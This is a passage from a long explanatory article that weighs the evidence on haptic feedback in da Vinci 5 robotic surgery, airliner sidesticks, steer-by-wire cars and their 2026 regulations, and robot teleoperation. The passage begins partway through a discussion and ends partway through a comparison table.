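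Kneuertz and colleagues analysed the logs of 444 chest operations by 73 American surgeons during the system's first year or so. The surgeons were experienced, with a median of 592 earlier da Vinci operations. The median force was 1.79 N with the feedback off, 1.67 N on Low, 1.45 N on Medium and 1.32 N on High.

The steady decline is consistent with feedback reducing force, but the surgeons chose their own settings. Those who handle tissue gently may prefer High, and a surgeon may turn the feedback down for a task that needs a firm pull. Only 13 per cent of the observations were at Off, and there was no separate control group.

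The study also measured time spent above 6.5 N, which fell from 0.0022 per cent at the Off setting to 0.0004 per cent at High. In a 96-minute lung operation, that is a drop from about an eighth of a second to a fiftieth. The 6.5 N threshold has no known medical meaning. Kneuertz and colleagues chose it because the system does not quantify force above that level.

*A pilot study on the impact of da Vinci 5's force feedback* (2025) covers patients' recovery in a smaller series of 68 colon operations between April and July 2024. Patients regained bowel function after an average of 0.8 days and went home after 1.4 days. Neither figure differed significantly between feedback settings. Force was lower on the High setting, at 1.54 N against 1.85 N, but this difference was not quite significant (p = 0.065).

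In its 2025 announcement, Intuitive described these results as a reduction in force "without negatively impacting primary outcomes". The study's title asks whether the feedback leads to less tissue trauma, and the study found no clear sign that it does. With so few patients, and stays that were already so short, it could easily have missed a real effect in either direction.

The largest reductions in force come from the smallest series, 13 rectal cancer operations by one expert surgeon, which Nishi, Hirano and Ishiyama (2026) report in *Quantitative analysis of da Vinci 5 force feedback technology*. With the forceps that held tissue steady, average force fell from 3.07 N with feedback off to 2.03 N on the Medium setting. With the forceps that pulled tissue taut for cutting, median peak force fell from 36 N to 10 N. Nishi and colleagues call the feedback a "safety brake", although it doesn't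 stop a surgeon from pulling harder.

There are several other explanations for the fall in peak force:

- The three Off cases were the surgeon's first three on the new machine, so the later improvement may simply be practice.
- The second pair of forceps was in use for about 82 minutes per case at Off but only 25 minutes per case on Medium. A shorter recording gives less opportunity for an extreme peak.
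- The peaks are far above the 6.5 N that Kneuertz and colleagues give as the limit of measurement, so their accuracy is uncertain.

The surgeon never used High because the resistance felt too strong and might have got in the way of smooth traction.

### Does less force mean better outcomes?

Many surgeons assume that force feedback helps patients. Robert Merritt, a co-author of the chest surgery analysis, told Ohio State University that the da Vinci 5's feedback "will translate to better patient outcomes". This is plausible because excessive force can tear tissue. But less force is better only up to a point, since the surgeon still has to pull hard enough to expose the right layer or tighten a knot.

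Force feedback may have a drawback in hysterectomy. A device summary from SAGES, an American society of gastrointestinal and endoscopic surgeons, reports a prospective trial in which more patients returned to hospital with vaginal bleeding after surgery with the da Vinci 5 than with its predecessor. As a result, surgeons are not supposed to use the force feedback needle driver, the instrument that holds the needle, in hysterectomy or fibroid removal. Intuitive's website still carried this restriction in December 2026. Surgeons who felt the tension may have pulled their stitches less tight, but this is a guess, because the summary doesn't give a cause and the trial compared two whole systems.

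Nobody has established how much force is safe, either. Kneuertz and colleagues cite an experiment on dogs in which grasping forces above 2 N damaged the lung and liver, and point out that average forces with the feedback on Medium and High stayed below that level. However, the dog experiment measured grip force, which the da Vinci 5's sensors don't detect. The median force in the chest operations was below 2 N even with the feedback off.

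Researchers have yet to report a trial that randomly assigns patients to surgery with the feedback on or off and compares their recovery. *Preliminary translational assessment of robotic surgery skills for vascular dissection*, published in July 2026, describes long-term outcome data as pending. Later news has been about availability. Intuitive announced European approval of the instruments in September, and in October Macdonald (2026), in *Revealed*, reported the first British operation with them.

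Such a trial would be easier to set up than it used to be, because researchers can simply turn force feedback off for the control group. It would have to be big, though. If force feedback cut complications from 8 per cent to 6 per cent, researchers would need roughly 2,500 patients in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

### Helpful or necessary

A feedback signal can help operators do better without being necessary for them to do the job to an acceptable standard. The laboratory comparisons test whether force feedback helps, and they make a good case that it does for beginners. The long record of robotic surgery without force feedback is better evidence on whether it is necessary.

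That record is good. Intuitive's 2026 analysis of more than 14 million operations, most of them from before the da Vinci 5, found no significant difference between robotic and laparoscopic surgery in complications, infections or deaths within 30 days. Robotic operations took about 24 minutes longer, but the odds of the surgeon having to switch to open surgery were 54 per cent lower.

Intuitive helped conduct that analysis, and much of the data was observational, but randomised trials have had similar results. *Robotic versus laparoscopic inguinal hernia repair* pools five trials with 518 patients and finds no significant difference in complications. *Robotic versus laparoscopic and open surgery for endometrial cancer* also finds similar rates of severe complications, and robotic operations were switched to open surgery less often than laparoscopic ones.

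So force feedback is not necessary for these common operations. It could still improve them, because the robot's better view and more agile instruments may have made up for the loss of touch. The record also leaves out operations that surgeons chose not to attempt. In *Qualitative perspectives of early surgeon users* (Erstad, Fazal and colleagues, 2026), one surgeon reported avoiding large hiatal hernias with earlier robots for fear of damaging tissue, and taking on more of them since getting force feedback.

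Surgeons can manage without touch because they watch a magnified view of the tissue throughout and make every movement themselves, so they see the effect of each pull almost at once. An operator who only supervises a machine, and looks at it now and then, has no such substitute for touch. The success of robotic surgery is therefore weak evidence that supervisors can do without feedback.

Even surgeons cannot always rely on sight in place of touch. Someone guiding a catheter sees only a poor X-ray or MRI image, and a force well below 1 N can puncture a vessel. A tumour beneath the surface may not be visible. Abayazid describes an experiment in which force feedback raised the accuracy of finding tumours by roughly 30 per cent compared with vision alone. For tasks like these, surgeons need either touch or another source of the same information, such as ultrasound.

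Feedback can also help people learn a job that they later do without it. Gomez, Mat Husin and colleagues (2024), in *Simulation training with haptic feedback of instrument vibrations reduces resident workload*, had 12 trainee surgeons practise stomach operations on a simulator. Half felt the instruments' vibrations through the controllers during the first four of five practice operations. All 12 then performed a total of 76 operations on patients without this feedback. Those who had trained with it reported a lower workload, though the difference was only just significant (p = 0.047) and did not show up in the first three operations alone.

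Erstad and colleagues interviewed 23 da Vinci 5 users. The more experienced ones tended to consider force feedback useful for teaching but had trouble saying what it added to their own operations.

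## What pilots learn from controls that move

Surgeons who work through a robot make every movement themselves, but on an airliner one of the two pilots mostly watches. This monitoring pilot checks the instruments and the flying pilot's actions, and takes over if something goes wrong. Both pilots have a full set of controls, but the monitoring pilot's set moves with the flying pilot's only on some aircraft.

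### Columns and sidesticks

On a Boeing 737, cables run from the pilots' control columns to the hydraulic machinery that moves the control surfaces on the wings and tail. A rod joins the two columns, so when one pilot pulls a column back, the other column moves back too.

Fly-by-wire replaces the cables with electrical signals. Sensors measure how far the pilot has moved the control, and computers work out what commands to send to the surfaces. Designers can then choose whether the two sets of controls move together. Boeing kept columns that move with the autopilot on its fly-by-wire 777. Airbus gave the A320, which entered service in 1988, passive sidesticks, short sticks on the outer side of each seat with only springs and dampers inside. Each one moves only when its own pilot moves it. Wolfert (2024) points out in *The Effects of Haptic Feedback on a Pilot Monitoring’s Performance* that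 the other pilot's stick is also hard to see, because it is on the far side of the cockpit and moves only a short distance.

Both pilots can therefore steer at once without realising it. The computers add the two inputs, up to the equivalent of one stick's full travel, so two half-pulls make a full pull and a full push cancels a full pull. A recorded voice says "DUAL INPUT" unless a more urgent warning is sounding. To take over properly, a pilot has to press a button that cuts off the other stick.

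An active sidestick has motors as well. Software can use them to make one stick copy the other, or to stiffen or shake a stick. The F-35 fighter has active sidesticks. According to *A review of active inceptor systems technology* (Qi, Whidborne and Lu, 2026), the first civil aircraft certified with them were Gulfstream's G500 and G600 business jets, in 2018. In these jets the two sticks move together and also follow the autopilot. When Gulfstream compared its active stick with a traditional control yoke, ten pilots recovered from upsets an average of six seconds faster with the stick. However, the test did not measure how well a second pilot could monitor the one flying.

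### Feeling an input before the aircraft responds

A large aircraft takes a moment to respond to its controls, partly because the computers have to process each command. Linked sticks let the monitoring pilot feel the other pilot's input immediately. If the sticks are passive, he or she has to infer the input from the aircraft's pitch, bank or rate of descent, and by then a mistake has begun to take effect.

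A linked stick also helps the monitoring pilot understand why the aircraft is moving. One pilot interviewed for Uehara and Niedermeier's *Influence of Coupled Sidesticks on the Pilot Monitoring's Awareness During Flare* said that unlinked sticks made it impossible to know whether some movements came from turbulence or from the other pilot. Another said that when the aircraft drifts off the approach path, a linked stick shows whether the pilot flying is already correcting. If so, the monitoring pilot can attend to something else.

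The most direct test of this comes from a helicopter simulator at DLR, the German Aerospace Center. In *Electronic Coupled Active Sidesticks in Dual Pilot Helicopters for Instructional Flights*, Sampaio paused the simulation to test the situation awareness of pilots acting as instructors. Their share of correct answers was 16 percentage points higher with linked sticks than with unlinked ones. On questions about the student's inputs it was 53 points higher, but there were so few answers that the true difference could be anywhere from 21 to 74 points. Only four pilots took part. It isn't surprising that people know more about a movement they can feel, and the experiment doesn't show that they act on it sooner.

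An accident at Heathrow in 2000 shows what can happen when one pilot's stick doesn't move with the other's. As an Airbus A321 descended through 60 feet, the first officer pulled the stick almost all the way back and held it there until touchdown. The aircraft landed hard and bounced, and its tail hit the runway. British investigators concluded that the captain could not have known about the first officer's inputs, because the captain's own stick had not moved. The captain then pushed forward without pressing the takeover button, so the first officer's input still counted. Investigators of other accidents, including the loss of Air France 447 in 2009, have raised the same concern.

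### No earlier takeovers in a 12-pilot study

Uehara and Niedermeier tested whether linked sticks help the monitoring pilot during the flare, when the pilot flying raises the nose just before touchdown to slow the descent. Twelve pilots, with 500 to 18,000 hours in the A320 family, monitored landings in a DLR simulator. The simulator had only one active stick, so the researchers replayed landings a test pilot had flown earlier, while an engineer in the other seat acted as the pilot flying. One of the five recorded landings was normal, two had too little nose-up input and two had too much. Each participant monitored all five twice, once with a stick that moved as the test pilot's had and once with one that stayed still.

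All 12 pilots rated the moving stick at least "useful" for perceiving the other pilot's inputs, and 11 said the same about anticipating what the aircraft would do. Eight said it made monitoring at least moderately easier. But the pilots did not take over sooner with it. In the 40 pairs of faulty landings that the researchers could compare, the takeover came earlier with the moving stick 21 times and later 19 times, which is about what chance would produce.

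Airline procedures probably explain much of this. Under these procedures, the monitoring pilot is supposed to watch for set limits, such as a pitch angle of 7.5 degrees, and the participants generally waited for the aircraft to reach that limit. Several said they trusted the instruments or the view outside more than the stick. One said the moving stick made little difference in the hard landings. In those, the mistake was pulling too little or not at all, so there was less movement to feel.

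The experiment could also have missed a benefit of moving sticks, because the pilots knew that some landings would go wrong and had practised taking over. In all 40 pairs they took over with both kinds of stick, so the experiment could not show whether a moving stick alerts pilots who would otherwise do nothing. Wolfert cites this research as evidence of faster takeovers, but the landing study found no such effect.

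### Passive sidesticks in the accident record

Wolfert first looked for a difference in real accidents, using reports from 72 national investigation bodies on events between 2009 and 2018. Wolfert counted tailstrikes, in which the rear of the fuselage scrapes the runway, and hard landings that damaged the aircraft. Excluding turboprops and any event that involved bad weather, mechanical failure or an unusually high workload left 40 hard landings and 129 tailstrikes.

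Aircraft with passive sidesticks made 31 per cent of jet flights but had 47.5 per cent of the hard landings and 41.8 per cent of the tailstrikes. Per flight, they had about twice as many hard landings and 1.6 times as many tailstrikes as aircraft with linked controls. Both differences were statistically significant, but the difference in hard landings is based on just 19 in aircraft with passive sidesticks, where about 12 would be expected if the rates were equal. A rough calculation from these numbers puts the true ratio for hard landings between 1.1 and 3.7.

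The reports partly support the idea that the sticks contributed. In eight of the 19 hard landings with passive sidesticks, both pilots were steering at once, which made the situation worse. In five, the investigators or the monitoring pilot said that being unable to perceive the other pilot's inputs was a factor. Five also happened on training flights with an instructor on board, compared with one among aircraft with linked controls.

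Other explanations are possible, though. Airbus built all the passive-sidestick airliners in service in 2007, and other manufacturers only began to adopt the design over the next decade, so anything else that distinguishes an Airbus could affect the comparison. Wolfert points to how Airbus sticks work during landing. At higher altitudes, moving the stick sets how fast the nose rises or falls. Below about 100 feet, it directly sets the position of the elevator, the surface on the tail that controls pitch. This change comes just as the pilot has to begin the flare by hand. Of the hard landings with passive sidesticks, 79 per cent followed a stable approach, whereas 74 per cent of those with linked controls followed an unstable one. The pilots flying in the passive-sidestick hard landings also had less experience, averaging 939 hours on the aircraft type against 2,660 for those with linked controls.

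The shape of the aircraft also matters for tailstrikes, since a long, low tail leaves less room for error. Wolfert found no significant relationship between tailstrikes and either tail length or ground clearance, but the comparisons covered only ten aircraft types, too few to support Wolfert's conclusion that geometry did not explain the difference. With ten types, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be significant. Wolfert also suggests that crews of aircraft prone to tailstrikes may get more training in avoiding them, which could hide a real effect of geometry.

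The reports are an uneven sample. Most countries' investigation bodies did not publish reports online, and investigators may never hear of a tailstrike that only scratches the paint. These gaps would bias the result if, for example, Airbus aircraft flew more often in countries that publish. Wolfert acknowledges that the cause of the higher accident rates remains uncertain.

### Wolfert's simulator study

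A simulator can hold the aircraft constant and change only the sticks. Wolfert recruited 20 airline pilots, 16 of whom had flown with passive sidesticks, to monitor flights in an A320 simulator at Coventry University. An experienced captain flew from the other seat and made deliberate mistakes, failing to flare on some landings and pulling the stick fully back for ten seconds on some takeoffs, far more than a normal takeoff needs. Each participant faced both mistakes with standard passive sidesticks and with linked active ones. Half started with the passive sticks and half with the active ones.

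The table gives the number of participants, out of 20, with each outcome.

| Outcome | Linked | Unlinked |
|---|---|---|
| Took over during the faulty landing | 16 | 9 |
| Spoke up during the faulty landing | 15 | 3 |
| Prevented the hard landing, by Wolfert's count | 16 | 2 |
| Touched down at or below 2.6 g | 17 | 7 |
| Prevented the tailstrike | 14 | 4 |

Wolfert reports in the abstract that pilots with linked sticks prevented the hard landing in 90 per cent of cases, but the results chapter gives 16 out of 20, or 80 per cent. The figure for unlinked sticks is 10 per cent in both places. Unlinked sticks do better when judged by landing loads, though the difference is still large. The A320 model's limit at touchdown was 2.6 g, or 2.6 times normal gravity, and 85 per cent of landings with linked sticks stayed within it, compared with 35 per cent (seven of 20) with unlinked sticks.

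For tailstrikes, the shares are 70 per cent with linked sticks and 20 per cent without. In trials the tail hit the runway about 3.4 seconds after the captain began to pull. Successful takeovers came at an average of 2.4 seconds with linked sticks and 3.1 seconds with unlinked ones. Two participants with linked sticks gave a warning within half a second of the stick reaching its full travel, and one of them said "watch stick".

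Participants also reported lower workload with linked sticks when the captain made a mistake. Their overall ratings of their own situation awareness did not differ significantly, even though their performance did, which is another reason to distrust such ratings.

With differences this large, the small number of pilots is not the main problem. It matters more how closely the experiment resembled a real flight:

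- **No motion.** The simulator stood still, so participants could not feel the aircraft rotate, and the projected view was less detailed than a real one. Wolfert thinks most of them did not notice the tailstrikes with unlinked sticks. In a real cockpit they would have had more clues, so a linked stick would probably add less.
- **Staged mistakes.** Few pilots would hold the stick fully back for ten seconds on takeoff. Wolfert also had the captain begin the takeoff rotation 20 knots too slow, which gave participants an extra second to react but made the early part of the rotation look more normal.
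- **The takeover button.** Pilots with linked sticks didn't have to press one. Of the nine who took over during the landing with unlinked sticks, five forgot the button, and two of those pushed the nose down. The experiment therefore compared two takeover procedures as well as two kinds of feedback.
- **An excluded pilot.** A further participant was a close friend of the captain and trusted the captain so much that they never intervened. Wolfert left this person out. Including them would lower the success rate with linked sticks from 80 to 76 per cent.

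The missing button can't explain the whole effect, because pilots don't need a button to speak up, and five times as many spoke up when the sticks were linked. This is the best evidence in the study that the movement itself alerted them. It also suggests why the DLR landing study found no effect. Its pilots were expecting mistakes and took over with either type of stick, whereas many of Wolfert's pilots did nothing when their stick stayed still. Linked sticks may do more to help pilots notice a problem than to speed up those who are already looking for one.

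### The case for leaving sticks unlinked

Uehara and Niedermeier explain that Airbus left its sidesticks unlinked to avoid single failures that could affect both. If a rod joins two sticks and one jams, the other jams too unless a mechanism can separate them. A linkage also adds friction, inertia and backlash (looseness between connected parts). Passive sidesticks weigh less than linked columns, need less maintenance and leave a clear view of the instruments.

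Electronic linking removes the rod, but motors, sensors and software can also fail. Qi and colleagues list reliability, added weight and high cost among the obstacles to wider use of active sticks.

Linked controls also let two pilots push against each other. Sampaio cites accident reports from helicopter training, where rods normally link the controls. In those reports, interference with the controls was the second most frequent factor in loss-of-control accidents. The captain in Wolfert's simulator knew the mistake was deliberate, but a startled pilot might resist a takeover. Sampaio's solution is software that unlinks the sticks when the pilots push against each other with more than a set force, and gives one of them priority. Either pilot can also unlink the sticks with a button. Test pilots judged that both methods worked in the simulator, but the software needs its own warnings so that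 the crew know whether the sticks are linked.

Both risks are so small that it is hard to tell which is greater. Wolfert's data contain one hard landing for every 7.5 million flights. Even if unlinked sticks caused the entire difference in the accident record, linking them would have prevented only nine or ten of the hard landings counted over the decade. A designer would have to weigh that benefit, and any tailstrikes and rarer but deadlier accidents avoided, against the chance that a fault disables or misdirects both sticks.

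### Sticks that warn of the aircraft's limits

Motors in a stick can also let the pilot who is flying feel what the computers are doing. Every aircraft has a flight envelope, the range of speeds and loads within which it can fly safely. On a modern Airbus, the computers normally restrict any input that would take the aircraft outside this envelope. A passive stick feels the same whether or not the computers are restricting the pilot's input.

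*Haptic feedback for flight envelope protection* (Van Baelen, 2020) describes several attempts at Delft University of Technology to let pilots feel these limits. The first combined five cues. The stick gave a single tick as the aircraft approached a limit, grew stiffer in the direction that would make things worse and shook at dangerously low speed. It also moved by itself to indicate the right input when the aircraft was flying too fast or too slowly. Eleven Airbus pilots tried it in simulated icing and windshear, a sudden change in the wind. They said they were more aware of the situation, but their performance and safety margins didn't change significantly. They also couldn't always tell why the stick had moved or which direction the tick indicated.

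The researchers then added a display that explained the cues. Sixteen Airbus pilots understood the cues better with it, but again their flying did not measurably improve. They may already have been so good at staying within the limits that tests with small groups could not detect an improvement.

For the next version, the researchers kept only the vibrations and redesigned them to indicate a direction. *Using Asymmetric Vibrations for Feedback on Flight Envelope Protection* (Van Baelen, Ellerbroek and colleagues, 2020) describes pulses that push more strongly one way than the other, toward the input that would bring the aircraft back from the limit. If the aircraft is flying too fast, for instance, the stronger push is in the direction the pilot should pull. The pulses start at three times the weakest force whose direction people could identify in an earlier test, and they triple in strength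 as the aircraft nears the outer limit.

The 24 people who tested this version held private or light-aircraft licences. Half flew four runs with the vibrations and then four without, and the other half did the reverse. Switching the vibrations on or off made no clear difference to their flying. But those who started with the vibrations seemed to improve faster over the first runs, and they did not get worse when the vibrations stopped.

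In the last version, the stick used force to guide the pilot, moving to the position the protection system called for and becoming stiffer in the wrong direction. Twelve private pilots kept better safety margins with it from their first run, but their margins shrank again once it was turned off. Van Baelen recommends vibration for training simulators and guiding forces for real flight, where the help has to be available all the time.

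The results for private pilots may not carry over to airline crews, who know their aircraft far better. Qi and colleagues also warn that overly aggressive force cues can confuse pilots and reduce their trust in the system. Wolfert mentions a 2021 paper by Van Baelen and others in which one participant stalled and crashed the simulated aircraft while using touch cues, but the paper does not report whether the cues contributed to the crash.

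## How much of the raw signal to pass on

Motors in a sidestick let a designer choose which forces the pilot feels, and carmakers now have the same choice with steering. In a conventional car, a shaft joins the steering wheel to the front wheels, so the driver feels some of what happens at the tyres whether or not anyone planned it. A steer-by-wire car works without that connection. Sensors measure the angle of the steering wheel, one motor turns the front wheels to match, and another pushes on the steering wheel. The driver feels only the steering forces that the software produces through that second motor.

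*Technical Specification for Steering-Feel Simulation Units of Passenger-Car Steer-by-Wire Systems* (China Society of Automotive Engineers, 2025, title translated) defines the simulation unit as a device that gives the driver steering feel based on the steering angle, the resistance of the road and other inputs. The definition does not specify how much of the road's resistance the driver should feel.

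### How software computes steering feel

Weiss and Gerdes (2022), in *High Speed Emulation in a Vehicle-in-the-Loop Driving Simulator*, give a formula for the torque at the steering wheel that imitates an ordinary car:

τ_wheel = τ_damp + τ_inertia + W · (τ_align + τ_jack)

- τ_damp is damping, which resists fast turning of the wheel.
- τ_inertia makes the wheel feel as heavy as if it still had a steering column and rack attached.
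- τ_align is the aligning torque. In a corner, the sideways force on a front tyre acts slightly behind the point the wheel pivots around, so it tends to straighten the wheel. It depends on the slip angle, which is the angle between where the tyre points and where it is actually going.
- τ_jack is the jacking torque. Turning the front wheels lifts the car a little, and its weight pushes them back towards the centre. It depends on how far the driver has turned the steering wheel.
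- W is the assistance weighting, which imitates power steering. It equals 1 when the slip angle is zero and drops quickly to 0.2 as the slip angle grows.

If the aligning and jacking torques add up to 20 newton-metres (N·m) in a hard corner, the driver feels 4 N·m of that. Only the aligning torque depends on how well the tyres are gripping, while damping, inertia and jacking depend on what the driver does with the wheel.

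Weiss and Gerdes use a standard tyre model that treats the tread as a brush of small bristles, and this model shows why the aligning torque is useful. The bristles bend more towards the back of the contact patch, so the sideways force acts behind the patch's centre. As the slip angle grows, the bristles at the back start to slide, and the force moves forward until it acts at the centre and produces no torque. If x is the slip divided by the slip at which the whole patch slides, the sideways force is proportional to 3x − 3x² + x³ and the aligning torque to x(1 − x)³.

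| Slip (x) | Sideways force, % of maximum | Aligning torque, % of its peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 27 | 69 |
| 0.25 | 58 | 100 |
| 0.50 | 88 | 59 |
| 0.75 | 98 | 11 |
| 1.00 | 100 | 0 |

The tyre's torque on the steering peaks when the tyre is using only 58 per cent of its grip and has almost disappeared at 98 per cent, so the steering goes light before the front of the car slides. On ice, the peak torque is smaller and occurs at a smaller slip angle, which can help the driver recognise a slippery road. In a real car, the suspension geometry adds a torque that keeps growing with the sideways force, so the steering doesn't lose all its resistance.

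The assistance weighting can blur this signal. W also falls as the slip angle grows, so the wheel may feel lighter either because the tyres are losing grip or because the software is helping more. Conventional power steering can have the same effect, but the designer of a steer-by-wire car can choose almost any curve, within the stability limits that apply to all force feedback.

Weiss and Gerdes used this freedom to imitate a car at 60 mph in a real car travelling at about 20 mph. Their drivers wore virtual-reality headsets, and the display, the car's motion and the steering torque were all matched to the higher speed. This was a research vehicle on a closed track, but it shows how much the feel of the steering wheel can differ from what the road would produce.

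The formula also has no term for potholes, coarse asphalt or an unbalanced wheel. To let the driver feel these, a designer has to measure the forces at the front wheels, add them to the torque, and then decide which to keep.

### Informative and tiring vibrations

Engineers usually judge steering feedback by vibrations of up to about 30 hertz (Hz, cycles per second) and treat faster ones as a matter of comfort. But studies of steering feel show that fast vibrations can also make the feedback seem better, as Böhle, Schick and Müller (2024) point out in *Steering Feedback in Dynamic Driving Simulators*. They had 30 people drive a real car and then three simulated versions of it, and got valid data from 27. Ratings of the steering feedback changed significantly with the range of vibration in the steering wheel and the car's body. Vibrations of 10 to 30 Hz in the wheel improved the ratings.

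*Steering Feedback in Dynamic Driving Simulators* (Böhle, Schick and Müller, 2025), a follow-up by the same researchers, examined vibrations between 30 and 100 Hz. After a lap in a real car, drivers did four laps in a simulator that combined two tyre models with small shakers switched on or off. The shakers imitated vibrations from the engine and the turning wheels. Of the 42 participants, 33 produced valid data.

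The drivers gave the real car an average score of 7.70 for "road contact" on a scale from 1 to 10. In the simulator, the shakers raised the score from 6.42 to 6.89 with the simpler tyre model and from 6.23 to 7.06 with the more detailed one. The choice of tyre model, which affects how much of the road's texture gets through, made no significant difference overall, although steering experts preferred the detailed model. The simulator may have hidden part of the detailed model's benefit, because its steering system could not reproduce frequencies above 30 Hz and its moving platform could not reproduce those above 50 Hz.

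Engine vibration carries no information about the road, yet it improved drivers' ratings of their contact with the road. The ratings therefore seem to measure how much the simulator felt like a car. Designers can't use them to determine which vibrations help people drive. Neither experiment measured fatigue, so the results also don't show which vibrations are tiring.

Frequency alone doesn't separate the two kinds. A tyre with a circumference of 2 metres turns about 14 times a second at 100 km/h, so an unbalanced one shakes the steering at about 14 Hz. Rough asphalt can shake it at the same frequency. A filter that removes 14 Hz vibration for comfort also removes the sign of a faulty wheel.

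Whether to pass on a vibration should depend on whether the driver would do anything differently after feeling it. The steady rumble of a coarse but sound road requires no action, so on a long drive it only tires the driver. If the rumble changes because the road has turned to gravel, the driver should slow down. If a new vibration speeds up with the car, the driver should stop and look at the wheels.

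### Driving with altered steering feedback

Weiss and Gerdes cite two simulator studies that varied steering feedback. Toffin and colleagues found that these changes could greatly affect how well drivers controlled the car's sideways position. Cutlip and colleagues found that drivers taking over from automated driving had fewer collisions and were more aware of the transfer of control when the steering wheel gave appropriate feedback.

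Böhle and colleagues' 2024 paper cites several more simulator studies in which steering torque significantly affected lane-keeping and similar tasks. It describes the research as contradictory on whether drivers use vibration to recognise a road surface. The tyre model shows that steering torque contains a warning of a skid, but it can't show that drivers notice the warning or correct the skid sooner because of it. They could miss it, as Norman's second officer missed a control wheel moving in plain view.

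Drivers also get information from seeing the road and feeling the car turn and lean. In a simulator that doesn't move, they can't feel this motion and may depend more on the steering wheel than they would on a road. An experiment in a fixed simulator could therefore exaggerate the harm of weak steering feedback. But in a real car that is just starting to slide, the steering can go light before the driver sees or feels the car leave its intended path.

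### Steer-by-wire cars and the rules in 2026

Steer-by-wire cars are already on sale. In November 2024, the ET9, made by the Chinese carmaker NIO, became the first to win approval in China, and deliveries began in early 2025, according to the news site Huanqiu (*From "Innovation" to "Setting Standards"...*). globalchinaev's *China's new regulation enabling steer-by-wire to take effect in July 2026* (2025) also lists the Tesla Cybertruck, the IM L6 and the Infiniti Q50. Mercedes-Benz added the technology to its EQS as an option in April 2026.

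The makers advertise the filtering as a benefit. NIO says the ET9 removes more than 80 per cent of steering-wheel vibration and lets the driver choose between road-feel modes. Awan (2026) writes in *Mercedes‑Benz adds steer-by-wire to EQS* that vibrations from uneven roads "can now be eliminated" in the EQS. Neither description specifies which vibrations the driver still feels, and an 80 per cent reduction could be harmless or serious depending on what remains.

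China's new steering standard, GB 17675-2025, took effect on 1 July 2026. The previous edition already had rules for steering powered entirely by motors or hydraulics, and the ET9 won its approval while that edition was in force. So globalchinaev's report that the new standard ended a requirement for a mechanical connection between the steering wheel and the road wheels must be incomplete.

*Basic Requirements for Motor Vehicle Steering Systems* (consultation draft, July 2025) limits the force a driver needs to steer. For a passenger car entering a tight turn at 10 km/h, the limit is 150 N at the rim of the steering wheel, or 300 N after a steering fault. The steering must also return to the centre by itself. The main requirements include no rule about road feel, although the working group discussed one in April 2024.

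The draft's safety appendix covers the loss of feedback. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (2025) lists "loss of steering feel" in its drafting notes to the standard as a hazard of steer-by-wire cars, along with unintended steering and loss of steering control. It rates the hazard from B to D on the car industry's four-step safety scale, where D is the strictest. The torque at the steering wheel must stay above a minimum set by the manufacturer.

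To test this, engineers cause a fault while the car rounds a bend with an 80-metre radius at a sideways acceleration of 5 m/s² (72 km/h). They repeat the test in a slalom. The car passes if it stays within a lane 3.5 metres wide and meets the manufacturer's criteria.

The draft protects the driver from a steering wheel that suddenly goes slack, which could easily cause someone to turn too far, but it doesn't require the torque to carry any information about the road. If the feedback motor fails, the system may add friction or damping, and the notes accept this as a safe state for the feedback function. A wheel with a simple spring could pass the test and still feel the same on dry asphalt and on ice.

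The draft is much more specific about coded feedback. It requires a red warning light if one more fault could leave the car with no steering, and a yellow one for less serious electrical faults. If the power supply to the steering controls fails, the car must warn the driver and normally wait at least 60 seconds before it starts to slow down by itself. The draft also lets abnormal vibration, the kind of signal that carmakers are now filtering out, serve as an additional sign of a steering fault.

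UN Regulation 79 covers steering in the many countries that apply UN vehicle rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2025) records amendments of June 2025 that clarified the provisions for steer-by-wire. In March 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted a further series of amendments, which the Council of the European Union had instructed the EU's representatives to support in *Council Decision (EU) 2026/563* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs gives three purposes for that series, none of which concerns what a driver feels through the wheel: to allow the approval of automated vehicles, including those with no manual controls, to set transitional arrangements, and to let drivers slow down a remote parking manoeuvre sooner.

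### Finer touch for a robot's operator

Two robot studies from 2026 seem to support opposite advice to designers about how much of the raw signal to pass on. In *The Missing Touch*, Kota, Reardon and Colgate (2026) tested whether operators do better when they can feel where an object touches the robot's finger. A camera-based sensor on the finger recorded the contact pattern. A display under the operator's fingertip, with 32 small domes 3 millimetres apart, reproduced the pattern by inflating the domes at the matching places.

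The operators worked with the display switched off, with all 32 domes rising together, with the two halves rising separately, or with each dome moving independently. They could not see what they were doing, but they had ordinary force feedback the whole time, so even with the display off they could feel how hard the robot was pressing.

In the first task, 12 participants had to press one of two buttons 1 centimetre apart without pressing the other. Compared with no touch display, the full display cut the average time by 46 per cent and brought participants' movements 77 per cent closer to those they made with a bare finger. But much of the gain in speed came from having any display. The full display was not significantly faster than the one on which all the domes rose together, and it was not significantly better than the two-part display in speed or naturalness. Some participants found the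 two-part display easier to read, because a small button raised only a few of the 32 domes.

In the second task, 10 people rolled a peg back and forth under the robot's finger. Here, the full display was significantly better than either simpler version. It let operators feel where the peg was under the finger and how far it had rolled. They were 33 per cent faster than without the display, used fewer strokes and slipped off the peg less often. Raising all the domes together was not significantly better than having no display, since operators could already tell from the force feedback that they were touching the peg.

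Participants said the work became less mentally demanding as the signal became more detailed, contrary to the common assumption that a richer signal is harder work. Kota and colleagues suggest that the detail let people use the skills they already have in their fingers instead of working out what a vague signal meant.

The quality of the feedback also affected robots trained on recordings of the operators. A robot trained on peg-rolling recordings made with the full display needed 13 attempts to succeed 12 times, while one trained on recordings made without the display needed 19. This difference could be due to chance, though the first robot was also 29 per cent faster.

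### A few coded signals for two hands

Huang, Aseeri and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach in *Semantic Haptic Feedback Enhances Dexterous Robotic Teleoperation*. They use "semantic haptic feedback" to mean coded feedback through touch. Software monitors the forces on a robot's gripper and sends a message to a wristband only when something important changes. The whole study took place in a simulation, which participants saw through a virtual-reality headset.

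In a first experiment comparing ways to present the messages, the 12 participants preferred a steady squeeze of the wrist for "you have a firm grip" and a vibration for "you are about to break it". The vibration sped up from 2 to 20 pulses a second as the danger grew. This gives the operator more information than an on–off alarm, but still only about conditions that the software can detect.

Another 12 people then moved fragile cubes with one hand under four conditions: no added feedback, a coloured warning on the gripper, realistic pressure on the fingertips that rose with the gripper's force, and the coded wristband. The feedback made no significant difference to how many cubes they moved, dropped or broke. But the realistic pressure reduced average grip force by about 11 per cent compared with no feedback, and people tended to rank it first.

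The task in the third experiment was harder. Twenty people held a slippery container with the left gripper while putting cubes into it with the right. The container was designed to slip every 10 to 15 seconds, even if they held it firmly. The table compares the realistic and coded signals.

| Average | Realistic pressure | Coded signals | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes broken | 10.35 | 7.40 | No |
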